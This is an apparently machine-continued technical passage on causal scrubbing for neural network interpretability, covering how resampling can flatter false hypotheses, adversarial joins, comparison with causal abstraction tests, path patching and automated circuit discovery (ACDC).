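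But a large divergence doesn't always mean a different answer. Another circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. In the ten cases with the highest divergence, the circuit's most likely answer still matched the model's. The divergence was high because the original year was late in its century and left few valid endings, while the replacement year was early and allowed almost any ending.

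## Wrong explanations that score well because resampling breaks correlations

Comparing outputs example by example exposes most cancellation, but some false explanations still score well. Wherever a hypothesis treats two quantities as unrelated, causal scrubbing takes them from separate inputs. If the quantities are related, this usually lowers performance. But some relationships inside a network make its predictions worse, and breaking one of those improves the scrubbed model's score, which can hide a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis. Redwood Research described this problem when it published the method.

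### Splitting an error in two

Independent errors partly cancel each other. For any two terms $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X + Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

and drawing $X$ and $Y$ from separate inputs sets the covariance to zero. If the two terms usually err in the same direction, their covariance is positive, so their sum varies less in the scrubbed model than in the real one.

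A tester can create this effect from a single error term $e$ with variance $\sigma^2$ by rewriting it as $e/2 + e/2$ and giving each half its own node. If both halves come from the same input, they add up to an ordinary error with variance $\sigma^2$. If they come from separate inputs, with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{e_1}{2} + \frac{e_2}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

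With $k$ pieces it is $\sigma^2/k$, so enough splitting makes almost any random error disappear.

In Redwood's two-feature neuron, the interference between the features is $2pq\,uv$, which adds $4p^2q^2$ to the average squared error, or 0.25 if $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5. Splitting the interference in two and resampling the halves separately cuts this contribution to 0.125, although the interference in the real network is unchanged.

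This reduction in loss can offset the increase caused by leaving out something important. Suppose the target also contains $0.25w$, where $w$ is a third independent feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network computes this term perfectly. A tester who wrongly declares the term unimportant replaces $w$ with a random value, which adds 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 to the loss. A hypothesis that makes both mistakes therefore has the same average loss as the real network.

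Comparing outputs doesn't expose the false hypothesis either. The average squared distance between the original and scrubbed outputs is 0.5 for the correct hypothesis, which resamples the interference in one piece. It is also 0.5 for the false one, with 0.375 from the interference and 0.125 from the omitted term.

### Experiments 3c and 3d

Redwood's researchers found this effect in the parentheses checker. Experiment 3a tests the claim that head 2.1 collects the result of the horizon test from every position. The head's input at each position is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of attention layers 0 and 1 and MLP layers 0 and 1. In 3a, the whole sum at a position comes from one string with the right horizon result. Experiments 3c and 3d add the claim that the embeddings and attention layer 1 don't matter, so those two terms can come from any string.

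| Experiment | Strings drawn for each position | Loss ± standard error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | One for the whole sum | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% |
| 3d | One for attention layer 0 and both MLP layers, one for the rest | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% |
| 3c | One each for attention layer 0, MLP layer 0 and MLP layer 1, one for the rest | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% |

Both hypotheses claim more than 3a does, so the researchers expected them to score lower, but both scored higher. The gain in 3c is about 3.6 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to sampling error and as large as the gain from the corrected proportion in 3b.

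The researchers' explanation is that some strings pass the horizon test at a position but still carry a false sign of imbalance there, and that mixing terms from several strings weakens this sign. For example, suppose 2% of strings carry a false sign, all three important terms repeat it, and head 2.1 reacts if at least two of them do. When the terms come from one string, a balanced reference with 40 positions sets off a false alarm 55% of the time. When they come from separate strings, at least two must carry the sign by coincidence, which has a probability of about 0.12% at each position, and the false alarm rate falls to 5%.

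The intact model's tiny loss limits how much cancellation can raise a score, but it doesn't stop the hypothesis from scoring too well here. The scrubbed model in 3c still performs far worse than the intact one. The separate draws only reduce the damage from other swaps, and that damage should have revealed the flaws in the hypothesis.

The researchers concluded that the higher scores weren't legitimate. A hypothesis that allows the terms to come from several suitable strings also allows them all to come from one, as in experiment 3a.

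Another version of 3d took attention layer 1's output from the same random string at every position, instead of a new string for each. This raised the loss. Comparing only that version with 3a would have mixed two changes with opposite effects, so it is safer to change one sampling choice at a time.

### Passing in the answer

A hypothesis can also give the scrubbed model information that the real model never had. Redwood's example is a game in which each input is a number and a mode, EASY or HARD, with equal chance. The task is to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled value that a fixed function computes from the number. The rewards are:

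| Mode | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A model that can't compute hashes guesses right half the time. Guessing earns it 0.5 on average in EASY mode and −5 in HARD mode, so its best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode. This strategy earns 0.25 on average across both modes.

Suppose a tester claims that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode but the *correct answer* in HARD mode. The graphs have only an input and an output node. The test replaces each input with a random one for which the hypothesis gives the same output, then runs the real model on the replacement.

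For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, half of the permitted replacements are other HARD inputs with the answer 1, on which the model answers "I don't know" and earns nothing. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1. This guess earns 10 because it is right for the HARD input, even if it is wrong for the EASY one. The average reward in HARD mode is therefore 5.

For an EASY input, half of the replacements are EASY inputs with the same guess, which still score 0.5 on average. The other half are HARD inputs, which score 0.

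| Mode | Real model | Scrubbed model |
|---|---|---|
| EASY | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| HARD | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 2.625 |

The scrubbed model scores more than ten times as high as the real one, because the tester's graph computes the hash and the algorithm uses it to choose replacements. Shuffling the outputs gives an average of −1.125, so the hypothesis recovers 273%, and a careful tester would notice that something is wrong. But the same trick on a smaller scale could add just enough performance to make up for an omission elsewhere and bring the score to 100%.

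### Leaving out inhibition

A network may have a heuristic that works on some inputs, along with components that suppress it on others. On inputs where the heuristic works, those components only hurt performance. A hypothesis that leaves them out will overstate what the heuristic achieves. Redwood Research's example is GPT-2 small's negative name mover heads, which suppress the name that the name mover heads promote.

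Suppose a dataset contains only inputs on which the heuristic works. The heuristic raises the logit difference by 3, an inhibiting head lowers it by 1, and a mechanism the tester hasn't found raises it by 1, for a total of 3. The tester's hypothesis includes only the heuristic, so causal scrubbing replaces the outputs of the other two mechanisms with their outputs on random sentences. Those sentences contain different names, so suppose the replacements have no average effect on the logit difference for this pair. The scrubbed logit difference is then also 3, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score despite missing two of the three mechanisms.

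The parts of a real model that an explanation omits sometimes lower the model's performance, as the connections outside the indirect-object circuit did in the retest by Miller and colleagues.

### Letting an adversary add to the hypothesis

In each of these cases, accounting for the missing correlation would lower the score. Redwood's researchers therefore proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether any addition considerably changes the scrubbed performance. They credit most of the idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They describe the additions as making the hypothesis more specific, although they usually use that term for changes that permit more swaps, and each of these additions forbids some.

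The adversary's additions form a second hypothesis, and the test runs on the join of the two, which permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. To build the join, the tester first gives both interpretation graphs the same shape, adding nodes that do nothing where necessary. Each node of the joined graph then holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis, and two inputs are equivalent at that node only if both values match. For example, if one hypothesis groups digits by whether they are above 3 and the other by whether they are even, the join has four classes: 0 and 2; 1 and 3; 4, 6 and 8; and 5, 7 and 9.

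For experiment 3c, the adversary can propose that the sum at each position may come from any string, as long as all its terms come from the same one. In the graph, this means giving each term's node the entire string as its value. The original hypothesis requires the right horizon result, so the join requires a single string with the right horizon result. That is experiment 3a, and the score returns to 77%. The same addition works on the other examples:

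| Hypothesis | Measure | Original | What the adversary adds | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3c | Loss recovered | 84% | All terms at a position come from one string | 77% |
| Split interference | Loss from interference | 0.125 | Both halves come from one input | 0.25 |
| Hash game | Average reward | 2.625 | The replacement has the same mode | 0.25 |
| Omitted inhibition | Logit difference | 3 | The inhibiting head matters | 2 |

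The tester can respond by adding more to the hypothesis. In the inhibition example, adding the undiscovered mechanism brings the logit difference back to 3, and the hypothesis then includes all three mechanisms.

### Joins and the single worst swap

Shlegeris later asked why the test should use the fullest set of permitted swaps rather than the set that gives the hypothesis the worst score, and suggested that the second option was equivalent to an adversarial join. Another commenter pointed out a harsher option that is not equivalent to a join. If a hypothesis treats several values of a node as equivalent, the tester can replace all of them with whichever one worsens the score most. A join can't do this because it can only narrow the groups from which the algorithm draws at random.

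In the example of the sum that is always 2 too high, the false hypothesis is that the graph ignores the last number, which is either 1 or −1. Under any join, the replacement numbers keep their usual distribution, so changes from 1 to −1 are exactly as common as the reverse. Their effects on the error cancel out, and the average stays at 2 whatever the adversary adds. The worst swap exposes this cancellation by setting the last number to 1 on every input, which raises the error to 4 on half the inputs and leaves it at 2 on the rest, for an average of 3.

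However, the worst swap can also reject a true hypothesis. In the two-feature neuron, the interference really is noise. If both features occasionally reach 3, the worst swap would give every input an interference of 2 × 0.25 × 9 = 4.5, for a squared error of about 20 instead of the usual 0.25. The network tolerates interference of the usual size, but the worst swap doesn't preserve the usual distribution. Scheurer and colleagues supported looking at the worst case but expected it to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

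### Why the adversarial check is unfinished

Building a join requires two graphs of the same shape, but the two sides may have rewritten the network differently. Suppose a network adds three numbers. The tester writes the sum as $(a + b) + c$ and makes a claim about the node $a + b$, while the adversary writes it as $a + (b + c)$ and makes a claim about $b + c$. On the input 3, 4 and 5, the first node holds 7 and the second holds 9. A rule for when to swap one node's value doesn't determine when to swap the other's.

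The tester could put both nodes in one graph by averaging the two versions of the sum. But a swap at either node would change the answer only half as much, so the rewrite would hide errors much as 3c did.

ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

Redwood's researchers also had no settled way to reward specific explanations. A hypothesis that everything matters always gives the right average, and no addition can change that average, so the hypothesis would survive any adversary even though it explains nothing. One idea was to limit how much a hypothesis may reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs. In the run of the three-number example that used six items, the full hypothesis reduces their entropy by 0.63 bits, while requiring all six to be the same item would reduce it by about 50 bits. A limit between those numbers would rule out requiring identical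 items, but nobody had worked out what the limit should be.

An adversarial process would probably also produce explanations too complicated for people to understand. The researchers thought this might be acceptable, because in many of the uses they hoped for, programs or AI systems would handle the explanations rather than people.

### Why a checker may never catch every false explanation

The researchers had hoped causal scrubbing could check explanations the way proof assistants such as Lean check mathematical proofs. This would have worked if ignoring a correlation could only worsen the scrubbed model's performance, because every omission would then count against the hypothesis.

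They came to regard explanations of networks as defeasible arguments, which may be reasonable given everything known so far but which a later argument can still overturn. A valid proof doesn't have this weakness, because nobody will find a better proof of the opposite conclusion. An explanation of a network always includes the claim that nothing else matters, and one more correlation can overturn that claim. In the inhibition example, a perfect score falls to 67% when someone points out the inhibiting head.

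The number of possible omissions grows very quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ subsets, even without dividing each head's output into features. Redwood's researchers guessed, without proof, that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. If they are right, a practical checker has to use a weaker standard, such as whether an explanation survives the objections that a capable adversary can find.

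Shlegeris later regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses rather than as a way to compute one strong prediction of a hypothesis. A false hypothesis can still make a correct prediction. Shlegeris also wasn't sure that the fullest set of swaps always gives the most demanding prediction. Experiment 3c is a counterexample, because it permits more swaps than 3a but was easier to pass.

### ARC's work on combining explanations

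ARC needed a formal notion of explanation for its research, and its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* lists causal scrubbing as one that might work. ARC later studied heuristic estimators, hypothetical algorithms that make a best guess at the value of a mathematical expression from a set of arguments about it. In one of ARC's examples, the expression is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no arguments, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the digit for the square root of 101 is 5 raises the guess to 90.5.

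*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. The causal scrubbing estimate in 3c fails this standard, because anyone who knows that errors in the terms tend to occur together can predict that the estimate is too favourable.

To meet the standard, an estimator has to combine arguments that overlap. ARC studied this in a simple problem, estimating the average product of several normally distributed variables with mean zero from their covariances. With four variables, the answer is a sum of three products:

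$$\underbrace{c_{12}c_{34}}_{T_1} + \underbrace{c_{13}c_{24}}_{T_2} + \underbrace{c_{14}c_{23}}_{T_3}$$

Suppose one argument gives $T_1 + T_2$ and another gives $T_2 + T_3$. Adding them counts $T_2$ twice. If the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the best linear combination multiplies each partial sum by 2/3. If the two arguments covered all three products without overlapping, the best multiplier would be 1.

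With 20 variables there are more than 654 million products, so listing them all to find the overlap is impractical. ARC showed that computing the best multipliers exactly is intractable in general, because a fast method would also solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Estimating the overlap by random sampling can take exponentially many samples. ARC hasn't ruled out a better approximate method. However, it found no satisfying way to formalise the principle of unpredictable errors and shifted its focus to modelling the statistics of a network's activations.

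These results show that combining explanations can be hard even when both are correct and the problem is much simpler than a neural network, though they don't prove that joining two causal scrubbing hypotheses is intractable.

ARC also lists cherry-picking as an open problem. It doesn't want the way someone finds an explanation to bias the quantity they estimate with it. In the example with square roots, a person could reveal only the high digits. Revealing five nines would raise the estimate from 90 to 112.5, even if the remaining digits were low enough to keep the true total at 90.

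Optimising against the estimate makes the problem more serious. In a more recent plan, ARC would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small, which requires an estimator that is robust to adversaries. An automated search for hypotheses with high causal scrubbing scores carries a similar risk, because it can favour versions like 3c whose extra swaps happen to help. A tester can guard against that particular failure by rerunning the best hypotheses and, wherever the hypothesis permits, using one input for terms that were previously drawn from separate inputs.

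## Choosing between causal scrubbing and a causal abstraction test

Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should leave the network's performance unchanged. A tester can also make swaps that should change the output, use the explanation to predict the new output, and check whether the network produces it. Geiger and colleagues have been developing such tests since 2020, as part of a theory called causal abstraction.

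### Making the same swap twice

The Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed explanation is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal and then adds the third. On 1, 3 and 5, the subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9. On 4, 5 and 6, the subtotal is 9. To test whether a certain neuron holds the subtotal, the tester makes one swap in two places:

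1. In the explanation, run 1, 3 and 5 but replace the subtotal with 9. The answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
2. In the network, run 1, 3 and 5 but replace the neuron's activation with its activation on 4, 5 and 6.

If the network now outputs 14, that is evidence for the claim. If the neuron plays no part in the calculation, the output stays at 9. If the neuron instead holds the sum of the first and third numbers, the swap inserts 4 + 6 = 10, the network adds 3, and the output is 13.

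This operation is an interchange intervention. The tester runs the network on the base input and takes the replacement from a source input. Inside the network, this is the same as resampling ablation, but here the tester also performs it on the explanation.

The theory treats the network and the explanation as two causal models, in which someone can set any node to a chosen value and see what follows. Let $i$ be an intervention on the model graph $G$, and let $\tau$ translate activations into values in the interpretation graph $I$. The explanation is an exact causal abstraction if, for every intervention,

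$$\tau(G_i) = I_{\tau(i)}$$

where $G_i$ and $I_{\tau(i)}$ stand for the values of all the nodes after the intervention. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the change and then running the explanation.

Testers rarely know $\tau$, because they rarely know how a network encodes a feature. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using the same source input in both graphs. The tester then compares only the final outputs, which need little or no translation. Matching outputs is a weaker condition than exact abstraction, since intermediate nodes can disagree without affecting the output.

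### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr\big[\text{output of } G \text{ after the swap} = \text{output of } I \text{ after the same swap}\big]$$

If the source input is always the same as the base input, the swap changes nothing, and the test measures only how often the explanation and the intact network give the same answer. A network can score 100% on that and much lower when the source and base differ.

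Geiger and colleagues work through a task with four shapes in two pairs, where each shape is a triangle, square or pentagon. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. Their explanation has one node for each pair, which records whether its shapes match, and a final node that compares the results. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so the tester can swap the value of either pair's node in 81² = 6,561 ways, and the values of both from separate sources in 81³ = 531,441 ways. The researchers set a small network's weights by hand to follow this algorithm, and they confirm with code that the network and explanation agree on all of these swaps. For a large network, the tester has to sample swaps instead of checking them all.

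### How the two tests differ

Erik Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev compared the two methods in 2023. Garriga-Alonso is also one of causal scrubbing's authors.

| | Causal scrubbing | Causal abstraction test |
|---|---|---|
| Source inputs | Only those that leave the values in $I$ unchanged | Any |
| Expected result | Performance stays the same | Output changes as the explanation predicts |
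| Graph | Treeified | Usually the original graph |
| Swaps in one run | As many as the hypothesis permits | One node or several, as the tester chooses |
| Output of the explanation | Never used | Compared with the network's output every time |
| Partial failure | Change in average performance | Share of swaps with different outputs |

Early papers on causal abstraction swapped only one node of the explanation at a time, which fails to rule out some false explanations. Jenner and his co-authors give the example of a network that decides whether a number is between 5 and 10 by taking a majority vote of five identical checkers. The false explanation is that two checkers test for "at least 5", two test for "at most 10", one tests for both, and the answer is true if at least four succeed.

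Swapping any one checker never reveals the mistake, but swapping both of the supposed "at least 5" checkers can. Suppose the base is 7 and the source is 1. After the swap, three of the network's checkers still output true, so its answer stays true. Under the explanation, only three checks succeed, so the answer should be false. Later versions of the abstraction test allow several swaps at once, so they can detect this mistake. Causal scrubbing also detects it. On a dataset of 1, 7 and 18, the intact network outputs true a third of the time, but the scrubbed network does so only 11/48 of the time, or about 23%.

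Treeification lets causal scrubbing combine inputs in ways that ordinary interchange interventions can't. Suppose the input is a single bit. Node B copies it, node C passes on both the input and B's bit, and node D reads B and C. D outputs the bit it gets directly from B, unless the copy of B's bit that came through C differs from both that bit and the input bit that C passed on. In that case, D outputs the opposite bit.

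The proposed explanation is that the output is B's bit and C adds nothing. Swapping B changes both copies of B's bit, while swapping C changes both bits that C passes on. The copy that came through C therefore always matches at least one of the others, and the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. In a treeified graph, all three bits can come from different inputs. If the tester represents C as a constant-valued node whose only input is B, causal scrubbing draws the three bits separately, and the network gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

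Geiger and colleagues also define recursive interchange interventions, in which a replacement comes from a run that already contains a swap. The tester could take C's activation from a run in which B had a swapped value and insert it into a third run. This produces the same combination of bits, so the tester can get the benefit of treeification without causal scrubbing. One of causal scrubbing's developers sees treeification more as a way to state more precise hypotheses, such as that a head matters to only one later head, than as a way to make the test stricter.

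### Two false explanations under both tests

In the two-bit example from *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, the network returns the first bit and the false explanation is that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing leaves the average loss at 0.5, measured against the XOR of the bits. The abstraction test compares the two answers directly:

| Input | Network | Explanation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
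| 00 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

They disagree on half the inputs, so the accuracy is 50%, which is chance level. Adding an intermediate node and swapping it also gives 50%, because the network then returns the source's first bit while the explanation predicts its second.

The abstraction test detects the mistake here because of how it scores the runs. Causal scrubbing would also detect it if the tester used the network's own outputs as labels. The error rate would then rise from 0 to 0.5, the same as with shuffled labels, so the hypothesis would recover 0%.

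When there is no cancellation, the two tests can agree exactly. In the three-number example, the rival network's A checks whether either of the first two numbers is above 3, and D copies A. Under causal scrubbing, the explanation that A checks only the first number led to wrong answers in 19.2% of runs. If the tester swaps A in the abstraction test, the network's answer depends on the source's first two numbers, but under the explanation it should depend on the source's first number and the base's second. The answers differ when the source's first number is 3 or less and exactly one of the source's and base's second numbers is above 3. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.48 = 19.2%. Swapping B, or both nodes, gives the same figure.

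The headline scores still look very different. The interchange intervention accuracy is 80.8%, while the loss recovered, using error rates, is only 29%. Interchange intervention accuracy needs a baseline as much as a scrubbed loss does. Here, each of the two answers is true 84% of the time, so they would match 73% of the time even if they were unrelated, which makes 80.8% unimpressive.

### Causal scrubbing inside the theory of causal abstraction

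The 2025 journal version of the theory by Geiger and colleagues covers many interpretability methods. They classify causal scrubbing as an ablation method for testing whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, but give two reasons why it doesn't fit their general account of circuit analysis. First, the graph of a separate explanation determines which of the network's connections belong to the circuit. Second, the algorithm intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit.

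They also point out that the algorithm uses the explanation only to choose source inputs. It never intervenes on the explanation, so swaps in the network have no counterpart there. They therefore represent causal scrubbing with a high-level model that has just three variables (the input, the output and a switch for whether scrubbing is on), rather than as a test of whether the explanation is an abstraction of the network. The test is whether turning on the switch leaves the behaviour intact. The high-level model is the same for every hypothesis, and only the swaps that the switch turns on differ.

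This is a fair description of the algorithm, but their account of the score doesn't match Redwood's. They describe the proportion of performance maintained as equivalent to scoring each run 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The false explanation of the two-bit network scores 50% on that measure, because the scrubbed output is a random bit. Redwood's published measure compares averages, which scrubbing doesn't change in this example. The restated score is a different test, though a safer one to use.

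### Checking one step at a time

Jenner had earlier proposed a third approach, locally consistent abstractions, which checks each step of the calculation separately. It requires an explicit translation $\tau$ for every node that the explanation covers. For a node $X$ in the explanation, let $f_X$ compute its value from its parents, and let $g_X$ be the corresponding step in the network. The condition is

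$$f_X(\tau(\text{parents})) = \tau(g_X(\text{parents}))$$

Translating the parents' activations and then taking a step in the explanation should give the same value as taking a step in the network and then translating the result. The tester usually has to learn the translations from data, and the explanation passes if any set of translations works. The test doesn't allow translation at the output, because a tester could then translate every output to the same value and pass without explaining anything.

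Because each check covers one step, small errors don't build up. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation is the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. The error at each step is tiny, but after enough steps the two simulations end up in completely different positions, so the explanation would score as worthless under both causal scrubbing and the abstraction test. Most people would consider it a very good explanation of how the network works, though a poor way to predict its output.

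### Explanations that only some of the tests accept

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Abstraction test | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node holds the whole input | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Errors cancel on average | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Contains an invented step with no effect on the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Mentions only one of two identical mechanisms | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
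| Fails only when three inputs mix, as in the single-bit network | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

If every node in the explanation keeps the entire input until the last step, causal scrubbing has nothing to swap. In the abstraction test, the explanation must still produce an answer when its nodes hold different inputs. Suppose D′ copies the input held by A′ and ignores B′. Swapping B should then never change the answer, but in the real three-number network it often does.

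Suppose a network always outputs true, and its node A checks whether a number is above 3. A tester wrongly claims that A checks whether the number is even and that the network then ignores the result. Both output-based tests accept this claim because no swap can change the output. The local check rejects it because A has the same activation on 4 and 5, and no translation can turn one activation into both "even" and "odd".

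Both causal scrubbing and the abstraction test can detect a duplicate mechanism that the explanation omits. Suppose a network computes the same number twice and outputs the average, but the explanation mentions only the first copy. If both copies hold 6, the output is 6, and the local check finds nothing wrong as long as the tester takes both activations from the same input. Causal scrubbing resamples the second copy because the explanation omits it, and if the replacement is 2, the output falls to 4. In the abstraction test, swapping only the first copy moves the output half as far as the explanation implies it should.

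Local consistency also often accepts the claim that a node is constant when the node has the same value throughout the dataset but would behave differently on unfamiliar activations. The other tests may give the node a new combination of activations and reveal the more complicated mechanism. It isn't obvious which result is right. If the tester wants to explain behaviour only on this dataset, a mechanism that the dataset never triggers may not belong in the explanation.

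### Does the ranking by strictness hold?

A 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of these approaches, followed by locally consistent abstractions and then causal scrubbing. Ranking full causal abstraction first is correct in theory. Jenner and his co-authors note that an exact causal abstraction always passes the local checks and the interchange intervention test. It also passes causal scrubbing if interventions can set nodes to any value, although Jenner and his co-authors thought that probably only the first two guarantees held. Under that condition, each step must give the right translated result whatever activations it receives, so the mixtures that causal scrubbing creates can't change the output.

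But testers can't check every possible value, and practical tests use activations from real runs. With that restriction, causal scrubbing can reject an explanation that passes every ordinary interchange intervention, as it does for the single-bit network.

The order of the other two approaches is wrong even in theory, because neither is stricter overall. Local consistency rejects invented steps that causal scrubbing accepts, but it often accepts an explanation that omits a duplicate mechanism, and causal scrubbing rejects such an explanation. The 2023 comparison, which the review cites, had already reached this conclusion.

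Jenner and his co-authors expected the methods to agree often in practice, though they based this on judgement rather than on experiments that ran both tests on the same network.

### Did Redwood Research repeat earlier work?

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in December 2022, the main post compared it with ablation, causal tracing and ARC's work on heuristic explanations, but didn't mention Geiger and colleagues. A reader commented that the method seemed very similar to their work. Someone replied that causal scrubbing was a pretty different algorithm for a related problem.

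Jenner disagreed. In both methods, a graph and its mapping to the network imply what should happen when activations are replaced with those from other inputs, and the tester checks whether it does. He listed four differences but considered them all differences in how the same idea was implemented. He later kept that general view but corrected the list, because he had overlooked treeification and because newer papers by Geiger and colleagues allowed several swaps at once.

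The complaint came up again in February 2023, in a comment on Stephen Casper's *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. Casper argued that AI safety researchers often reinvent or rename ideas from the wider field, but he called causal scrubbing an exciting approach to checking hypotheses. The commenter, who hadn't looked closely at causal scrubbing, suggested that it might be another case of duplicated effort.

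The Redwood authors replied that they had known the earlier work well before writing the post and considered their method importantly different. They said they had forgotten to cite the earlier work and hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper.

Geiger and colleagues had published the basic operation about two years before causal scrubbing, so the missing citation was a real fault. Causal scrubbing does add to their test, though. It provides a rule for choosing which swaps to make, and it encourages testers to rewrite the network's graph. The abstraction test could use rewritten graphs too, but Geiger and colleagues hadn't made them central to their method.

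### Which test suits which question

Causal scrubbing is suited to measuring how much of a network's average performance an explanation accounts for. It resamples everything the explanation leaves out. An abstraction test may swap only the activations that have a counterpart in the explanation, in which case the tester has to add other swaps to check the rest. Causal scrubbing also works when the explanation can't produce the network's output, such as an exact loss, because the explanation only has to sort inputs into groups.

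The abstraction test checks more directly whether a particular activation holds a particular variable. In the adding network, the tester changes the activation thought to hold the subtotal and sees whether the answer goes from 9 to 14. Causal scrubbing would swap that neuron's activation only between inputs with the same subtotal and check that the answer stays the same. Swapping the activation of a neuron that the network ignores would also leave the answer unchanged, so only resampling elsewhere in the network could reveal the mistake. A successful abstraction test also shows that someone can control the network's output through that activation.

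The data may determine which method to use. Causal scrubbing needs a second input with exactly the same feature value, which is hard to find when the feature is rare or continuous. The abstraction test can use any source input because the explanation gives a new prediction for each swap. If the outputs are also continuous, the tester can measure the average distance between the predicted and actual outputs instead of requiring an exact match. Each run of the abstraction test also takes less compute on a deep network, because the tester doesn't have to follow every path separately.

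If the tester can retrain the network, they can use the same swaps as training examples, taking the correct answer for each one from the explanation. The Stanford AI Lab calls this interchange intervention training. This training changes the network to fit the explanation, so it can't show how the original network worked.

Local consistency is useful when the tester suspects that an explanation contains invented steps. But a failure is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that the tester didn't learn a good translation.

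## How the method was received and what is used instead

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, its researchers expected it to be a big part of their future interpretability work. They left the field within months, and few others have run the full procedure since. Researchers have mostly used parts of it. Causal scrubbing restricts which paths carry information from the current input and swaps activations between inputs that share a feature. Path patching, automated circuit discovery and a set of statistical tests use only the restriction on paths or connections, while a study of a maze-solving network used only the swap.

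### Path patching

In path patching, the tester lists the paths that matter and uses two inputs in each run. The listed paths carry values from the reference input, and everything else uses values from the second input. Wang and colleagues named the technique in the indirect-object study, where they used it to measure one head's direct effect on another's queries, keys or values. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later formalised it for any set of paths.

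Suppose a tester of the three-number network lists the paths from the first number through A, from the second number through B, and from the label. If the reference input is (5, 6, 7) and the second input is (0, 3, 8), A runs on (5, 3, 8), B on (0, 6, 8), and C on (0, 3, 8).

This catches mistakes about where information comes from. On the rival network, where A also uses the second number, 19.2% of runs go wrong, the same as under causal scrubbing.

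But path patching can't test what A represents, because A always receives the reference's own first number. If A checks for numbers above 4 but the tester thinks the threshold is 3, the false claim still scores 100%, compared with 76% under causal scrubbing.

Redwood's own causal scrubbing tests of induction heads and the indirect-object circuit mostly had the same limitation, so for language models, the disadvantage of using path patching instead is smaller than the two methods' definitions suggest.

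Testing can still take a lot of computation. Miller and colleagues distinguish between intervening on nodes, edges and paths. Replacing a node's output affects everything downstream of it. Replacing the value on an edge affects only one receiving node, and replacing the value on a path isolates a single chain from input to output. They left paths out of their experiments because of the computation required. GPT-2 small has many millions of paths, but only about 32,000 edges when every head and MLP layer has its own node.

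### Automated circuit discovery

In a comment on Redwood's main post, Neel Nanda wondered whether causal scrubbing could help find circuits as well as verify them, and how often well-meaning people would find false positives. Another commenter replied that finding circuits this way was already pretty easy. A researcher can resample each node, keep those with the largest effect on performance, and repeat the search among the nodes that feed into them.

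ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is a systematic version of that search, and one of its authors has said that causal scrubbing inspired it. As *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes it, the researcher supplies a graph of the model, prompts that show the behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then works as follows:

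1. Start with the whole graph as the candidate circuit $H$.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current node, replace the value it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than $\tau$, remove it permanently.

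In symbols, where $G$ is the full model and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without the edge, the edge goes if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

With a threshold of 0.01, the algorithm removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.200 to 0.206. The threshold limits the increase at each step but not the total, so thousands of small increases can add up. Researchers should therefore also check the final circuit's divergence.

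ACDC's best-known result is on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a war's dates with an end year later than the start year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The resulting circuit included all five types of component the researchers had identified.

The search was less reliable elsewhere. Its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which it visited a node's parents, and it failed in some settings. The comparison also uses circuits found by hand as the correct answer. One of these, the indirect-object circuit, kept only half of the original logit difference under causal scrubbing, so agreement with it is weak evidence that a search has found everything relevant.

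ACDC outputs a list of connections without labels, so the researcher still has to work out what each component does. It also can't represent the claim that two connections matter separately but not as a chain, because information from P can reach R in a circuit with edges from P to Q and from Q to R.

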